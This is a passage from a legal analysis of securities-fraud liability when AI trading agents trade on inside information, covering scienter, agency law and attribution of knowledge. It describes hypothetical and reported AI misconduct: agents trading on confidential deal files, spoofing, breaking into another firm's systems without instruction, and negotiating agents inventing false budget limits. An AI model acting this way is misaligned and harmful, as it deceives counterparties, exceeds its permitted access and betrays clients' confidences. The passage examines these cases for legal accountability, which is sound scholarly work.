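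The results differ most clearly if the agent was already planning to buy. Suppose in the tip case it had drafted an order for 100,000 shares an hour before the employee's message arrived, and then placed the order unchanged. Under knowing possession, the draft makes no difference. Under the awareness rule, the draft would probably not count as a plan, and the 30 days would not have passed, so the bank would have to rely on the defence for firms. Under *Adler*, the draft would be the bank's best evidence, though a jury could still ask whether the message made the agent buy sooner or accept a higher price. Under *Smith*, the draft might be enough for an acquittal.

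If the court does not attribute the employees' knowledge to the firm, the government has difficulty under every standard. Even under the use standard, a causal link between the file and the trade may not be enough without someone who knew the information. The jury in *Smith* had to find both that the defendant knew the information and that it caused the sale, and *Adler*'s inference of use begins with an insider who holds the information. In the shared-files case, the agent's records may provide better evidence of cause than prosecutors usually get, but nobody both knew the information and took part in the trade.

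If the merger takes the form of a tender offer, there is little dispute over causation. Rule 14e-3 refers to a person "in possession of" the information, and even the Eleventh Circuit accepted that the SEC had adopted a possession standard there. The government would still have to identify a person whose possession satisfies the rule.

### Asking an AI for another reason to trade

In the cases so far, the agent had the information and the buyer may not have. But a person could also hear a secret about a company, ask an AI to analyse the company without mentioning the secret, and buy if the analysis is favourable. Axelrod and Engelmyer warn that this could give defendants a "ready-made defense" and perhaps create reasonable doubt. They concede that a suspect could have done something similar with Google searches ten years ago, but AI makes it far easier to build a coherent case for the investment.

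Traders invented reasons for their trades long before AI. Ross Frankel, Teicher's co-defendant, was an analyst at the investment bank Drexel Burnham Lambert. In March 1986 he bought options in American Brands on the day he learned who was planning to bid for the company. He waited until after the purchase to ask the colleague who had tipped him off to research the company. When the SEC started asking questions, Frankel rehearsed four innocent explanations with that colleague, including that his father had once invested in American Brands. The jury convicted Frankel of securities fraud, perjury and obstruction of justice.

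The defence does little to help under the possession or awareness standard, because the person knew the secret when they bought. Handing the trade to an agent that doesn't know the secret changes little, since the person is still the buyer. Under the use standard, the AI's analysis is relevant, but it does not explain why the person asked about that company on that day. If the tip prompted the question, it helped cause the trade, even if the analysis was genuine and correct. Records of the conversation could weaken the defence by showing that the person asked for reasons to buy ten minutes after a phone call from an insider. The defence is more plausible for an investor who has run the same analysis on hundreds of companies every week and bought whichever ranked highest.

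The mosaic theory defence denies that any single piece of nonpublic information was material, so if it succeeds, the trader wins under every standard. Teicher described his business as combining public information with rumours and immaterial "tidbits". The court replied that a trader who knows that one piece is material in itself can hardly call it irrelevant to the whole. Axelrod and Engelmyer list other prominent defendants who failed with the argument, including the hedge fund manager Raj Rajaratnam.

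A model that finds patterns across thousands of documents gives a firm a more convincing mosaic than a human analyst could. The mosaic is also more likely to include a piece that is both nonpublic and material, and Michael and colleagues note that reasonable people can disagree about what is material. If every piece was public or immaterial, the mosaic theory should protect the conclusion however accurate it is. Gesmer Updegrove observes that a model can produce the economic equivalent of insider knowledge without using any inside information. That counts as legitimate research under a rule based on fraud.

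### Inside information in training data

A system can record when an agent opens a file, but training leaves no comparable record of what the model learned from each document. Gesmer Updegrove notes that models don't record which data influenced a particular output, which makes it harder to show that a model used specific information. It also notes that models can retain patterns from confidential data months later, when the information itself may be stale.

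Suppose a brokerage trains a model on its clients' orders, which no employee reads. The model might learn general habits, such as how large funds split a big sale into small ones. That knowledge is probably not inside information about any particular company. But the model might also learn that a named pension fund is halfway through selling its entire stake in a company. That fact could well be material until the sale ends or becomes public, and if the model sells the same shares ahead of the fund in the meantime, the fund has good reason to complain.

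Under the possession and awareness standards, the government would need someone who knew about the pension fund's sale. The engineers who assembled the training data knew that it contained client orders, but not what those orders were. The brokerage plainly used the data to build its model, but under the use standard the government would have to link one client's order to one of the model's trades. In principle, an expert could train a second model without the client's orders and see whether it made the same trade, much as the Illinois judge asked the jurors to imagine. For a large model this would be very expensive, and the second model might trade differently for reasons unrelated to the missing orders.

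Gesmer Updegrove describes a more ambitious theory, still untested, that training a model on the information is itself misuse. *O'Hagan* is an obstacle because the fraud in that case was complete only when the fiduciary used the information to buy or sell securities. Training a model is not buying or selling, so the SEC would still have to find a trade and connect it to the data. A case against the brokerage over its controls would be easier, because the SEC would not have to prove that anyone had traded on the information. The SEC brought a case like this against the trading firm Virtu over its traders' access to customer orders.

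## Intent to deceive when no person chose the trade

Even if a firm broke a duty and its AI agent traded because of inside information, there is no fraud under Rule 10b-5 without scienter. This is probably the hardest element to prove when the agent chose the trade, because software has no state of mind that the law recognises and the people involved with the agent may not have known about the trade.

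### What counts as scienter

The leading case is about careless auditors. Leston Nay, who ran a small Chicago brokerage, persuaded customers to invest in high-yield "escrow" accounts that did not exist, and kept the money. The accounting firm Ernst & Ernst audited the brokerage for two decades without discovering the fraud. Nay forbade anyone else to open his mail, even when he was away, and the customers said a proper audit would have uncovered this rule and led to an investigation. They accused the auditors of "inexcusable negligence" but not deliberate fraud.

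In *Ernst & Ernst v. Hochfelder* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against the customers, holding that section 10(b) does not cover negligence because the words "manipulative", "device" and "contrivance" describe intentional misconduct. It also held that an SEC rule cannot go further than the statute that authorizes it. The Court defined scienter as "a mental state embracing intent to deceive, manipulate, or defraud". In *Aaron v. SEC* (1980), it held that the SEC also has to prove scienter under Rule 10b-5, whatever remedy it seeks.

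*Hochfelder* left open whether recklessness could be enough, and most courts have since decided that it can. A common definition, which appears in the National Law Review's *Can AI Act With Scienter?* (2024), requires "an extreme departure from the standards of ordinary care" that creates a danger of misleading buyers or sellers. The danger must be either known to the defendant or so obvious that the defendant must have been aware of it. An engineer who forgets to check one file permission is negligent, but one who switches on a trading agent after reading a warning that it can open every deal file may be reckless.

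A criminal conviction under Rule 10b-5 also requires wilfulness. Peterson and Nolette (2025), in *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter*, cite the general federal rule that a person acts knowingly if they know the facts that make up the offence, and wilfully if they also know that their conduct is unlawful. In securities cases, courts have often applied a slightly lower standard, requiring only that the defendant realised the conduct was wrongful.

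Scienter is different from awareness of the information. Suppose a portfolio manager reads about a merger in an email and buys the target's shares, wrongly believing that the companies announced the deal that morning. She is aware of inside information but does not mean to deceive anyone. Conversely, a manager could tell an agent to search the deal team's files, trade on whatever it finds and never report the details to him. He intends to cheat the bank's clients, although he never learns which companies are merging.

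This difference partly explains why courts disagree about whether a trader must use inside information to be liable or only knowingly possess it. Axelrod and Engelmyer report that the Ninth Circuit in *Smith* preferred the use standard because it fitted the scienter requirement better. A person who has inside information but trades for an unrelated reason has not obviously intended to deceive anyone.

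### The argument that nobody is liable

When an agent trades on its own, a defendant could argue as follows:

1. Securities fraud requires scienter.
2. Only a legal person, meaning a human being or an organisation such as a company, can have scienter.
3. An AI model is not a legal person.
4. No human being knew of the trade or intended it.
5. Therefore nobody committed securities fraud.

A company is a legal person, so the argument also assumes that a company can have scienter only through its people.

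*The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation* (Bathaee, 2018) argues that a machine-learning program's behaviour reveals little about what its creators or users intended. When programmers write explicit instructions, a court can often infer their purpose from the code. Someone who writes a program to break into computers, for example, probably intended to break into computers. A machine-learning model contains no such instructions. Bathaee's example is a trading program whose only goal is to maximise profit. Its creators may be unable to predict whether it will pursue that goal by manipulating the market, and a court may be unable to work out afterwards why it traded as it did.

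The more opaque the model is, the more serious this problem becomes. Bathaee calls a model a strong black box if nobody can work out which information determined its decision, even by analysing its outputs afterwards. With a weak black box, experts can probe the model and roughly rank the factors that mattered, so tests of intent may still partly work. A trading agent is probably closer to a weak black box, because investigators can rerun the task without the confidential document and see whether the agent still buys.

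A model's opacity is a bigger obstacle to proving why the agent traded than to proving scienter. A court can read the emails, test reports and meeting notes of a bank's managers to find out what they intended, even if no one can explain the model's decisions. But a private investor needs evidence of intent much earlier. Bathaee points out that courts dismissed some early lawsuits over high-speed trading algorithms before trial because the complaints did not allege enough about intent. In one commodities case, the court held that the defendants had to have a "conscious object of influencing prices", and that knowing their actions might affect prices was not enough. Plaintiffs have an easier standard to meet under Rule 10b-5, where recklessness usually suffices.

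Bathaee proposes a sliding scale. If a person makes the decision with an AI's help, existing tests of intent should mostly work. If the AI acts autonomously, liability should depend on how transparent it is, what limits its creators or users set and how closely they monitored it.

Peterson and Nolette, lawyers at the firm Wiley Rein, make the argument for criminal law. They imagine a small trading start-up that uses an agent to trade when its human traders are unavailable. The firm programs it to maximise returns without violating securities law. Unknown to the firm, the agent's training material includes a version of federal law from before 2010, when Congress explicitly banned spoofing (placing orders you intend to cancel in order to move the price). The agent therefore treats spoofing as legal and does it on a large scale.

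No human at the start-up knowingly or wilfully broke the law. Its staff at worst negligently failed to notice the outdated material, and Peterson and Nolette argue that constitutional due process generally prevents courts from imprisoning people for someone else's acts without some personal blame. Convicting the company is also difficult because, as an appeals court they quote put it, corporate criminal liability "depends on the wrongful intent of specific employees".

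The example is persuasive partly because it leaves out any sign that the staff noticed the spoofing. Widespread spoofing produces thousands of cancelled orders, which would normally appear in the firm's trading records. If a trader had seen them and let the agent continue, the case would look different.

Peterson and Nolette expect prosecutors to turn to civil statutes, which typically require a less culpable state of mind. That would help less with insider trading, because *Aaron* requires scienter in the SEC's civil cases too. The SEC could still rely on recklessness and would face a lower burden of proof.

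Hall presents the missing defendant as a problem for all of securities law. In *The vanishing defendant*, which Davis Polk summarises, he writes that liability, disclosure and enforcement all depend on being able to trace conduct to people and judge "their intent and control". His next article is about market manipulation. Davis Polk quotes him as saying that courts have always built this offence "around an actor whose intent is to mislead the market". Hall's later article on the Hugging Face attack raises the same problem about a real incident.

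The argument that no one is liable is in one respect even stronger for insider trading than for manipulation. A spoofer's orders mislead other traders directly, so the deception is visible in the market data. An insider's order looks like anyone else's, and the deception lies in what the trader hid from someone who trusted them. If the bank's staff did not know about the trade, they could not have hidden it from the client.

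Peterson and Nolette expect courts or legislatures to close the gap in liability eventually. Manabat argues that existing law does not fully cover the risks from AI, but that financial institutions could still be liable.

### Whether securities fraud requires a human mind

Rule 10b-5 requires scienter, but the government has other options. *Aaron* also held that the SEC need not prove scienter under two parts of section 17(a) of the Securities Act of 1933. Those provisions cover fraud in the offer or sale of securities, so they might apply if an agent sold shares ahead of bad news, but not if it bought them before a merger. In a tender offer, Rule 14e-3 covers a person who has inside information and "has reason to know" that it is nonpublic and came from one of the companies involved. That requirement is easier to meet than scienter, though some person still has to possess the information.

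Gervais and Nay (2026) give a more ambitious reply in *The Phantom Agent*. They accept that an AI model is not a legal person but deny that this settles the question of intent. They see intent in law as a tool that courts use to assign responsibility, and argue that it has never been simply a fact about someone's mind. In *Lucy v. Zehmer*, a 1954 Virginia case, a man claimed he was joking when he agreed to sell his farm. The court enforced the sale because his words and conduct had seemed serious. Courts also convict companies, which have no minds, of crimes based on what their employees intended.

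On this view, a court could treat an agent's conduct as intentional in order to hold the people or firms behind it responsible. "The AI is the means of attribution, not its target", in a phrase that the law firm Jones Walker picks out in its commentary on the article. Gervais and Nay suggest that courts consider five factors:

- **Autonomy and initiative:** whether the system chose its own strategy without human control.
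- **Goal persistence:** whether it adapted to obstacles and kept pursuing the same goal.
- **Inducement of reliance:** whether its makers designed it to win people's trust.
- **Opacity:** whether its behaviour is too obscure for anyone to explain or reconstruct.
- **Deployment context:** whether it works in a high-risk field such as finance, or with vulnerable people.

The researchers also ran two experiments. In the first, an agent had to build a working web server while they introduced missing software, permission errors and other faults. In 50 trials it never switched to a different goal, even when it gave up. In the second, pairs of agents negotiated 100 software licences. They often invented budget limits and cost constraints to get better terms, although their instructions did not suggest this.

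The second experiment is more relevant to fraud, because it shows that an agent with an ordinary commercial goal may make false statements to achieve it. But stating a false budget limit in a negotiation is very different from planning to betray a client's confidence, and the agent in the tip case says nothing to the client.

The five factors are a proposal by Gervais and Nay, not an existing legal test, and they fit Rule 10b-5 poorly. In the tip case, the agent itself decided to buy, its reasons may be hard to reconstruct, and it works in finance. Three of the five factors therefore favour treating the purchase as intentional, but none of them concerns deception. Opacity is an especially strange sign of intent because it makes the agent's reasons harder to discover. Gervais and Nay include it to keep deployers from escaping liability by using systems that nobody can explain. That may be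 a good policy, but in *Hochfelder* the Supreme Court based the scienter requirement on the words of the statute, and a lower court can't replace that requirement on policy grounds.

They are also cautious about criminal law. They reject attributing a guilty mind to the AI itself, and accept that the same conduct might count as intentional in a negligence or injury case but not in a criminal one. This approach is hard to apply to Rule 10b-5, which supports both civil and criminal cases. Even if a court treated the agent's purchase as intentional, it would still need a legal basis for attributing that intention to the bank.

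### What the people around the agent knew

The claim that no human knew of the trade or intended it is the weakest part of the argument, because it depends on the facts of each case. Michael and colleagues suggest questions the SEC could ask the people who designed or supervised the model: who approved the data sources, whether anyone knew those sources contained inside information, who monitored the restrictions, and whether a person reviewed the model's output.

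Michael and colleagues think the central question is whether people have built systems that "foreseeably" allow inside information to influence trades. That test fits what regulators expect from a firm's controls, but it is too broad for fraud, because a person can miss a foreseeable danger through carelessness. Under *Hochfelder*, the SEC must show that someone knew of the danger, that it was too obvious to miss, or that someone deliberately avoided finding out.

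In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the Supreme Court said that a person is wilfully blind if they believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. Courts also call this conscious avoidance. With a trading agent, the fact might be that the agent is using confidential deal files. A manager who strongly suspects this and tells engineers to stop recording which files the agent opens could meet both conditions without hearing about a particular merger.

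Gervais and Nay argue that a court may infer knowledge if a deployer declines to test how its system behaves under stress. They say their own experiments show that such testing is practical. Skipping a test is weak evidence on its own, because firms also skip tests to save time or money. Cancelling the testing after the first results looked bad would be much stronger evidence.

The agent's design can also provide evidence. In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) propose that courts examine an AI's goals, ability to predict consequences and safety features as indirect evidence of human fault. If a bank rewards its agent only for profit and lets it open any file, a court might conclude that the designers did not care how it made money. But the same design could result from inexperience. Mukherjee and Chang also treat safety features as evidence of whether people took proper care,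 which is a question of negligence.

Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports that a public interest law group sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack in a California state court in September 2026, alleging that the company knew that hundreds of its agents were out of control and lacked proper safeguards. OpenAI says the suit has no merit (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). The case is not about securities fraud, but if a firm's trading agents broke into a company's server, an investigator would also want to know what the firm's managers knew about the agents beforehand.

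This approach can also put the blame on the wrong person. Mukherjee and Chang worry that blame may fall on whoever was closest to the AI, regardless of how much control that person had. Their example is a fatal 2018 crash involving an Uber self-driving test car. Prosecutors declined to charge the company and later charged the safety driver. At a bank, it might be a junior employee who approves an agent's orders all day but can't change which files it can access.

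### Recklessness in the tip case

If the employee in the tip case knew it was wrong to tell the agent about the merger and hoped it would buy, then a person intended the trade, and the no-liability argument fails. But if the employee mentioned the merger while asking for help with a memo, the SEC would have to look for recklessness among the people who launched and supervised the agent.

Test results could be the most damaging evidence. Suppose the bank gave the agent 200 simulated tips before launch and it traded on 30 of them. A manager who read those results and launched the agent unchanged knew that it might trade on inside information, and a court could well find that reckless. The bank's instruction never to use inside information would then do its defence more harm than good, because the instruction and the tests together show that the bank knew such trades were wrong and knew that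 the instruction did not prevent them.

The result would probably be different if engineers had fixed the problem and a second round of 200 tests had produced no violations. The manager would then have had good reason to think the agent was safe, even if the fix later failed. If nobody read the first report, the bank was probably only negligent, unless somebody avoided reading it on purpose. Published experiments in which other models traded on tips are weaker evidence, because a manager could reasonably believe that a newer model with different controls would behave differently.

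The timing of an ignored alert matters because the defendant must have scienter when the trade takes place. If the bank's monitoring software raises an alert after the agent has bought all 100,000 shares, ignoring it does not turn the earlier purchase into fraud. The later sale at $52 does not rely on inside information, because the merger is public by then. Suppose instead that the agent buys 10,000 shares a day for ten days, and on the second evening a compliance officer reads an alert that the agent has received news of a merger. If the officer does nothing, a court could find recklessness in the purchase of the remaining 80,000 shares, which account for $960,000 of the $1.2 million profit.

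The number and quality of the alerts also matter. An officer who receives 500 a day, almost all of them false, and closes this one without reading it may be overworked. An officer who has already confirmed several similar incidents with the same agent is harder to excuse.

The SEC could also ask why an employee who knew about a merger could send messages to an agent that trades shares. If nobody at the bank had thought about this, it was probably negligence. But if the compliance department had asked to close the channel and the head of trading had refused because the messages improved returns, keeping it open starts to look like intent.

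A criminal case would be harder to prove on most of these facts. The manager who launched the agent after 30 failures might say he expected the bank's monitoring to catch any real violation. A court could find that belief reckless in a civil case, but prosecutors would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that he realised he was doing something wrong.

### Where the argument still holds

The no-liability argument is strongest when the deployer supervised the agent carefully and the agent did something nobody had foreseen. Suppose the bank had kept its deal staff from contacting the agent, tested it repeatedly and investigated every alert. The agent then asked the bank's scheduling software for a free meeting room, and the reply included the title of a confidential meeting about a merger. Within a minute, the agent bought the target's shares. No employee knew about the trade or ignored an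 obvious danger, and it is doubtful that anyone was even negligent. The bank would have a strong defence under Rule 10b-5, even though it profited from its client's secret.

Careless firms can benefit from the argument too. In the shared-files case, someone forgot to lock a deal file. Like the auditors in *Hochfelder*, that person may have been negligent without intending to deceive anyone. The scienter requirement also gives firms a reason not to test their agents, since a bad test result is evidence of what the firm knew. Ayres and Balkin warn more generally in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* that basing liability on intention might give people who use AI immunity.

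The recklessness standard limits this problem, because a firm cannot plead ignorance of a danger so obvious that it must have known about it. Connecting a profit-seeking agent to every file in an investment bank may already create such a danger. The standard is less useful against the owner in the retail case, who turned off the approval step. The brokerage offers that option to all its customers, so using it is hardly an extreme departure from ordinary care. The case against the owner would be stronger if they kept their employer's confidential documents in the inbox and had already seen the agent quote from them.

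In the break-in case, much depends on what the deployer knew about its own agent. Since July 2026, anyone running a trading agent could have read that AI agents had broken into another company's systems without being told to. Those reports alone probably don't make it reckless to deploy an agent that has never tried anything similar. The case for recklessness would be stronger if the agent had already tried to get past a login page during testing, or if the deployer had given it hacking tools that it didn't need for research.

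Even a careful deployer would struggle to argue twice that no person chose the trade. If the bank learned that its agent had obtained information about a merger from the scheduling software and let it keep trading with the same access, the next such trade would result from a decision by people who knew the danger.

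## When a firm or user answers for what its agent knew and did

A company can commit fraud although it has no mind, because the law treats much of what its employees do and know as the company's own acts and knowledge. If courts extended this treatment to AI agents, a bank whose software bought shares after processing information about a merger could be legally aware of the merger even if no employee was. Otherwise, the law might treat the bank as having bought the shares without that knowledge.

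The rules come from agency law, where an agent is a person who agrees to act for someone else, the principal, under the principal's control. Employees are the most common example.

### The rules for human agents

An employer is liable for a civil wrong that an employee commits within the scope of employment. This basic rule appears in the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), part of a summary of US case law that judges often follow. Conduct falls outside that scope if it is part of an independent course of action that the employee does not intend to serve any purpose of the employer. A trader is therefore acting within the scope of her job when she uses a client's secret to make money for the bank, but probably not when she uses it to buy shares for herself at home.

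Forbidding the conduct does not protect the employer. In *United States v. Hilton Hotels* (1972), the purchasing agent at a hotel in Portland, Oregon, threatened to stop buying from a supplier that would not contribute to an association promoting the city. His managers had told him at least twice not to do this. The Ninth Circuit still upheld the company's antitrust conviction.

Federal courts have generally applied employer liability to securities fraud as well. But Congress provided that, for insider trading, an employer does not owe the special civil penalty or damages under section 20A merely because it employed the offender. The employer may still owe them as a controlling person.

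Imputation, the attribution of knowledge, is a separate rule that does not depend on any wrongdoing by the employee. DeMott (2003), in *When Is a Principal Charged with an Agent's Knowledge?*, gives the example of Isabella, an art collector who hires Bernard to buy land for a museum. Before the sale closes, Bernard learns that someone else has an unrecorded claim on the land but doesn't tell her. The law treats Isabella as knowing what Bernard knew, so she takes the land subject to the claim.

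DeMott justifies the rule by the incentives it creates. An agent may keep quiet about facts that the principal would rather not know, and an outsider could rarely prove that the two had an understanding. Attributing the agent's knowledge to the principal makes that proof unnecessary. A firm might likewise prefer not to know what its trading agent reads, which is probably the best argument for extending the rule to software.

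The rule covers only facts that matter to the agent's duties, so a bank does not count as knowing a merger rumour that a cleaner overheard. US courts mostly ignore where the agent learned the fact. English courts have paid more attention to this, and one refused in 1884 to attribute to a company what its secretary had heard on the day of a relative's funeral. Even in the United States, courts do not attribute facts that the agent has a duty to keep confidential for someone else, so what a lawyer learns from one client does not count as another client's knowledge.

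Attribution also runs only from agent to principal. Suppose Isabella knows that a painting is a forgery and sends Bernard, who believes it is genuine, to sell it. Bernard does not count as knowing the truth, but Isabella is still liable for fraud because, in DeMott's words, she has used him as "an innocent instrumentality".

The rule that a principal is treated as knowing what its agent knows has an exception for agents who turn against the principal. *Pine Mountain Iron Co. v. Bailey* (1899), quoted in *Liability Of Principal To Third Parties Part 3*, applied it to an agent who acts "for himself, in his own interest, and adversely to his principal". An employee who is robbing the firm is unlikely to report it, so the firm does not count as knowing. Courts interpret this adverse-interest exception narrowly. New York's highest court requires the agent to have totally abandoned the principal's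 interests, and an employee whose fraud makes money for the firm has not done that.

### Adding together what several employees know

In a large firm, several employees may each know only some of the relevant facts. *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987) involved a customer who withdrew more than $10,000 in cash on 31 occasions, each time by handing a teller several cheques for smaller amounts. The bank had to report withdrawals of that size but did not. The trial judge told the jury that if three employees each knew one aspect of the reporting requirement, "the bank knows them all". The jury convicted, and the First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston, approved the instruction. It reasoned that companies divide knowledge into compartments and should not escape liability by doing so.

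Other courts have rejected this approach for fraud. In *Southland v. INSpire* (2004), a securities case, the Fifth Circuit looked for scienter in the individual officials who made or approved a false statement, not in the combined knowledge of the company's employees. In 2010 the federal appeals court in Washington set aside a verdict against the government contractor SAIC because the instructions had let the jury find a guilty state of mind by combining pieces of innocent knowledge.

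The Seventh Circuit has taken a middle position on what investors must allege to start a case. In *Makor v. Tellabs* (2008), Judge Richard Posner imagined General Motors announcing that it had sold a million SUVs in a year when it sold none. Investors would not need to name the guilty executive, because someone senior enough to approve that announcement must have known it was false.

Separating knowledge from intent makes the two lines of cases easier to reconcile. If one employee knows that a merger is coming and another knows that the agent can read the deal files, combining what they know gives a more complete picture, but it does not create an intent to deceive if neither means any harm. Even in *Bank of New England*, the government also had to prove that the bank acted wilfully, and the appeals court relied on evidence of the bank's flagrant indifference to its duties.

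### Whether software can be an agent in law

Under the Restatement of Agency, a computer program cannot be a principal or an agent, because only a person, which can include a company, can be either. The comment that Powell quotes in *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents* describes programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them", in the same category as animals and inanimate objects.

Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, also regard AI agents as tools. Agency requires both sides to consent, and software cannot consent. The law also controls human agents through penalties. An employee who exceeds their authority may lose pay or face a lawsuit, but these penalties do not deter a program. Kolt (2026) finds agency law useful for identifying the problems with AI agents, but doubts that its usual solutions, incentives, monitoring and enforcement, will work on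 systems that make decisions very quickly and in ways people cannot interpret.

Powell argues that the Restatement's position is out of date. The comment describes how the law treats programs "at present", and it seems to have been written for simple automated programs. Powell would recognise systems that can plan and respond to unexpected events as persons under agency law, either directly or through a company the software controls. In their 2011 book, *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents*, Samir Chopra and Laurence White proposed treating programs as agents and attributing the programs' knowledge to the people who use them.

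Roman law offers a precedent for holding an owner liable for the deals of an agent that is not a legal person. As Mukherjee and Chang describe it, a slave could do business with a fund that the master provided. The master was fully liable for deals he had ordered, and liable for other deals only up to the value of the fund. The dedicated account that a brokerage customer opens for an AI agent resembles such a fund, but US securities law does not cap the customer's liability at the account's balance.

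If a trading agent is an instrument, its trade is the deployer's own act. A bank that deploys one cannot argue that the agent went beyond the scope of its employment or acted against the bank's interests, because those arguments apply only to agents in the legal sense. But an instrument has no knowledge to attribute to the bank, so a confidential memo in the agent's working text would add no more to what the bank knows than a memo in a locked filing cabinet.

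If the software is legally the bank's agent, the bank could be treated as knowing whatever the software had read, but it could also use agency law's defences. The government would still have to prove scienter. An employer is vicariously liable only if an employee has committed the wrong, and a program without a guilty mind has not committed fraud. Changing the legal status of software would therefore help prosecutors prove awareness much more than intent.

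The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, seems to favour the instrument view. In *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility*, Atkins (2026) places AI in a long line of tools going back to the telegraph and says that "firms remain responsible for the outcomes of the tools that they deploy". He was speaking for himself, not for the agency, and his statement leaves open what a firm knows when only its tool has read the inside information.

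### Two decisions about fixed algorithms

Courts have already had to determine the state of mind behind trades that no person chose individually. In the leading US case, *United States v. Coscia* (2017), much of the evidence of state of mind came from the algorithm.

Michael Coscia, a commodities trader, hired a programmer in 2011 to write two trading programs. Each placed a small order that Coscia wanted filled, then much larger orders on the other side of the market. The large orders gave a false impression of supply or demand and moved the price towards the small order. The program then cancelled the large orders, usually within a fraction of a second, and did the same in the opposite direction to close the position at a profit. Coscia made about $1.4 million in about ten weeks.

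The ban on spoofing required prosecutors to prove that Coscia intended to cancel the large orders when he placed them. He said he had been willing to trade on every order, but the programmer testified that Coscia had asked for something "like a decoy" that would "pump" the market. The program cancelled the large orders after a set time, as soon as another trader accepted part of one, or once the small order was complete. On the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, about 36% of the small orders led to trades, compared with 0.08% of the large ones. The jury convicted Coscia on all 12 counts, and the Seventh Circuit upheld the verdict. Prosecutors did not have to show what he was thinking when any particular order was placed, because the program carried out a plan he had already made.

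*Quoine v. B2C2*, a contract dispute in Singapore, raised the question of whose knowledge counts when a program trades. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, where B2C2 traded using a program designed by Maxime Boonen, one of B2C2's directors. He had set a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, another cryptocurrency, for when the program lacked enough market data. That was about 250 times the normal price.

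On 19 April 2017, Quoine's failure to update some passwords cut its exchange off from outside prices, and most of the orders on it disappeared. Quoine's software wrongly calculated that two customers had too little collateral and automatically bought ether for them at the best price available, which was the fallback price Boonen had written into B2C2's software. B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for about 309 ether. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

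Quoine argued that the contracts were void because its customers had made a fundamental mistake about the price and B2C2 knew it. Nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades when they happened. The trial judge, Simon Thorley, noted that the programs did only what their instructions required and had "no mind of their own". He therefore looked at what Boonen knew and intended when he wrote the program. He accepted that Boonen had chosen the price as a safeguard, not to exploit someone's mistake, and ruled for B2C2.

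The Court of Appeal agreed by four to one in 2020, though it was willing to consider what the programmer had learned up to the moment of the contract. Jonathan Mance, who dissented, would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on seeing the trades. He believed such a trader would obviously have concluded that something had gone badly wrong.

Both decisions make sense for a fixed program because its author decides in advance how it will respond. Coscia chose the conditions for cancelling an order, and Boonen chose the price. The decisions are less helpful for an agent that encounters inside information long after deployment. An engineer who writes an agent's instructions in January cannot know about a merger that companies first discuss in June, so under Thorley's test the bank would not know about the merger either. The Court of Appeal's longer period would help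 only if the engineer learned about the merger before the agent traded.

It is also unclear who counts as the programmer. Boonen both designed the program and helped to run the company that used it. With a trading agent, the developer trains the model, the bank's engineers connect it to data, and a portfolio manager may write the instruction that leads to the trade. Each knows something different, so the dispute over collective knowledge arises again.

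The design of an AI agent can still be evidence of intent. If engineers gave the agent access to deal files, rewarded it for buying shares just before merger announcements and deleted its logs every night, a jury could infer intent, as in *Coscia*. An instruction to earn good returns within the law would be much weaker evidence.

Mance's test would be easier to apply to AI because it concerns the trade itself. An honest manager who saw the agent buy 100,000 shares one minute after it read about a secret merger would know that something was wrong. But the test holds a firm to what a hypothetical person would have known. That may be reasonable when deciding whether to undo a contract, but it does not satisfy the scienter requirement in US securities fraud. Thorley left open how the law should treat AI that could be said to have a mind of its own.

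### The tip and shared-files cases

In the tip case, whether the bank knew about the merger depends on the employee who told the agent. If the employee was advising on the deal, a court would probably attribute their knowledge to the bank. The duty to keep the client's secret should not prevent this, because the client confided in the bank too. If the employee heard about the merger from a friend, a court might still attribute that knowledge to the bank, but only if the merger mattered to the employee's work and they had no duty to keep it from the bank, so gossip from a payroll clerk would probably not count.

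If the employee wanted the agent to buy the shares, the employee committed the fraud and used the agent as a tool, much as Isabella used Bernard to sell the forgery. If the employee did this to make money for the bank, the bank is liable for the fraud even if it had told staff never to do it. The adverse-interest exception would not protect the bank, because the employee meant the bank to benefit and the bank kept the $1.2 million.

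The answer could change if the employee privately owned shares in the target and wanted the bank's large order to push up their price. Because the employee would then be acting for personal gain, the bank could argue that the conduct was outside the scope of employment and that the employee's knowledge of the scheme should not be attributed to the bank. The bank's own profit would still count against it.

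If the employee mentioned the merger only to get help with a memo, attribution may establish that the bank was aware of the merger, but not that anyone there had scienter.

The dispute over collective knowledge matters most in the shared-files case. The deal team knew about the merger, and the engineers knew the agent could search the document store, but nobody knew it had found the unlocked file. A court that followed *Bank of New England* could treat the firm as knowing everything both groups knew, while a court that followed *Southland* would look for a single person with a guilty state of mind and probably find nobody. Michael and colleagues suggest that the SEC could focus on an employee who knowingly gives a trading model access to confidential information, but in this case the access was accidental.

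The shared-files case would also change the most if courts accepted Chopra and White's proposal. The agent read the file and chose the trade, so courts would not need to combine what different employees knew. The firm would be aware of the merger because its agent was. It would then need the defence for firms in Rule 10b5-1, which requires proof that the individual who made the decision was unaware of the information. That would be very hard to prove if the agent counted as that individual.

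### The retail user and the broker's terms

If the law treats a retail investor's agent as an instrument, the trade is the owner's own act, but the owner knows only what they have personally learned. If the agent's knowledge counts as the owner's, someone who connects the agent to an inbox would be treated as knowing the contents of emails they had never opened. A court might well hesitate to accept that result.

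Robinhood holds its customers responsible for what their agents do. Adoni (2026), in *Getting to Know your (AI) Agent*, quotes a spokesperson who calls them "solely responsible for how the agents are built and any resulting actions". Robinhood also tells customers on its help page, *Trading with your agent*, that "all investment decisions are yours". Sophie Gerber, who runs an Australian regulatory reporting company, told Adoni that people who authorise an agent are responsible for its actions as if they had acted themselves.

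Robinhood's terms also make customers assume all risk for their agents' trades. Lawyers at Husch Blackwell, writing on LexBlog, think this suggests that customers are responsible even for their AI's civil, regulatory or criminal violations. But they add that the contract leaves the harder regulatory questions open.

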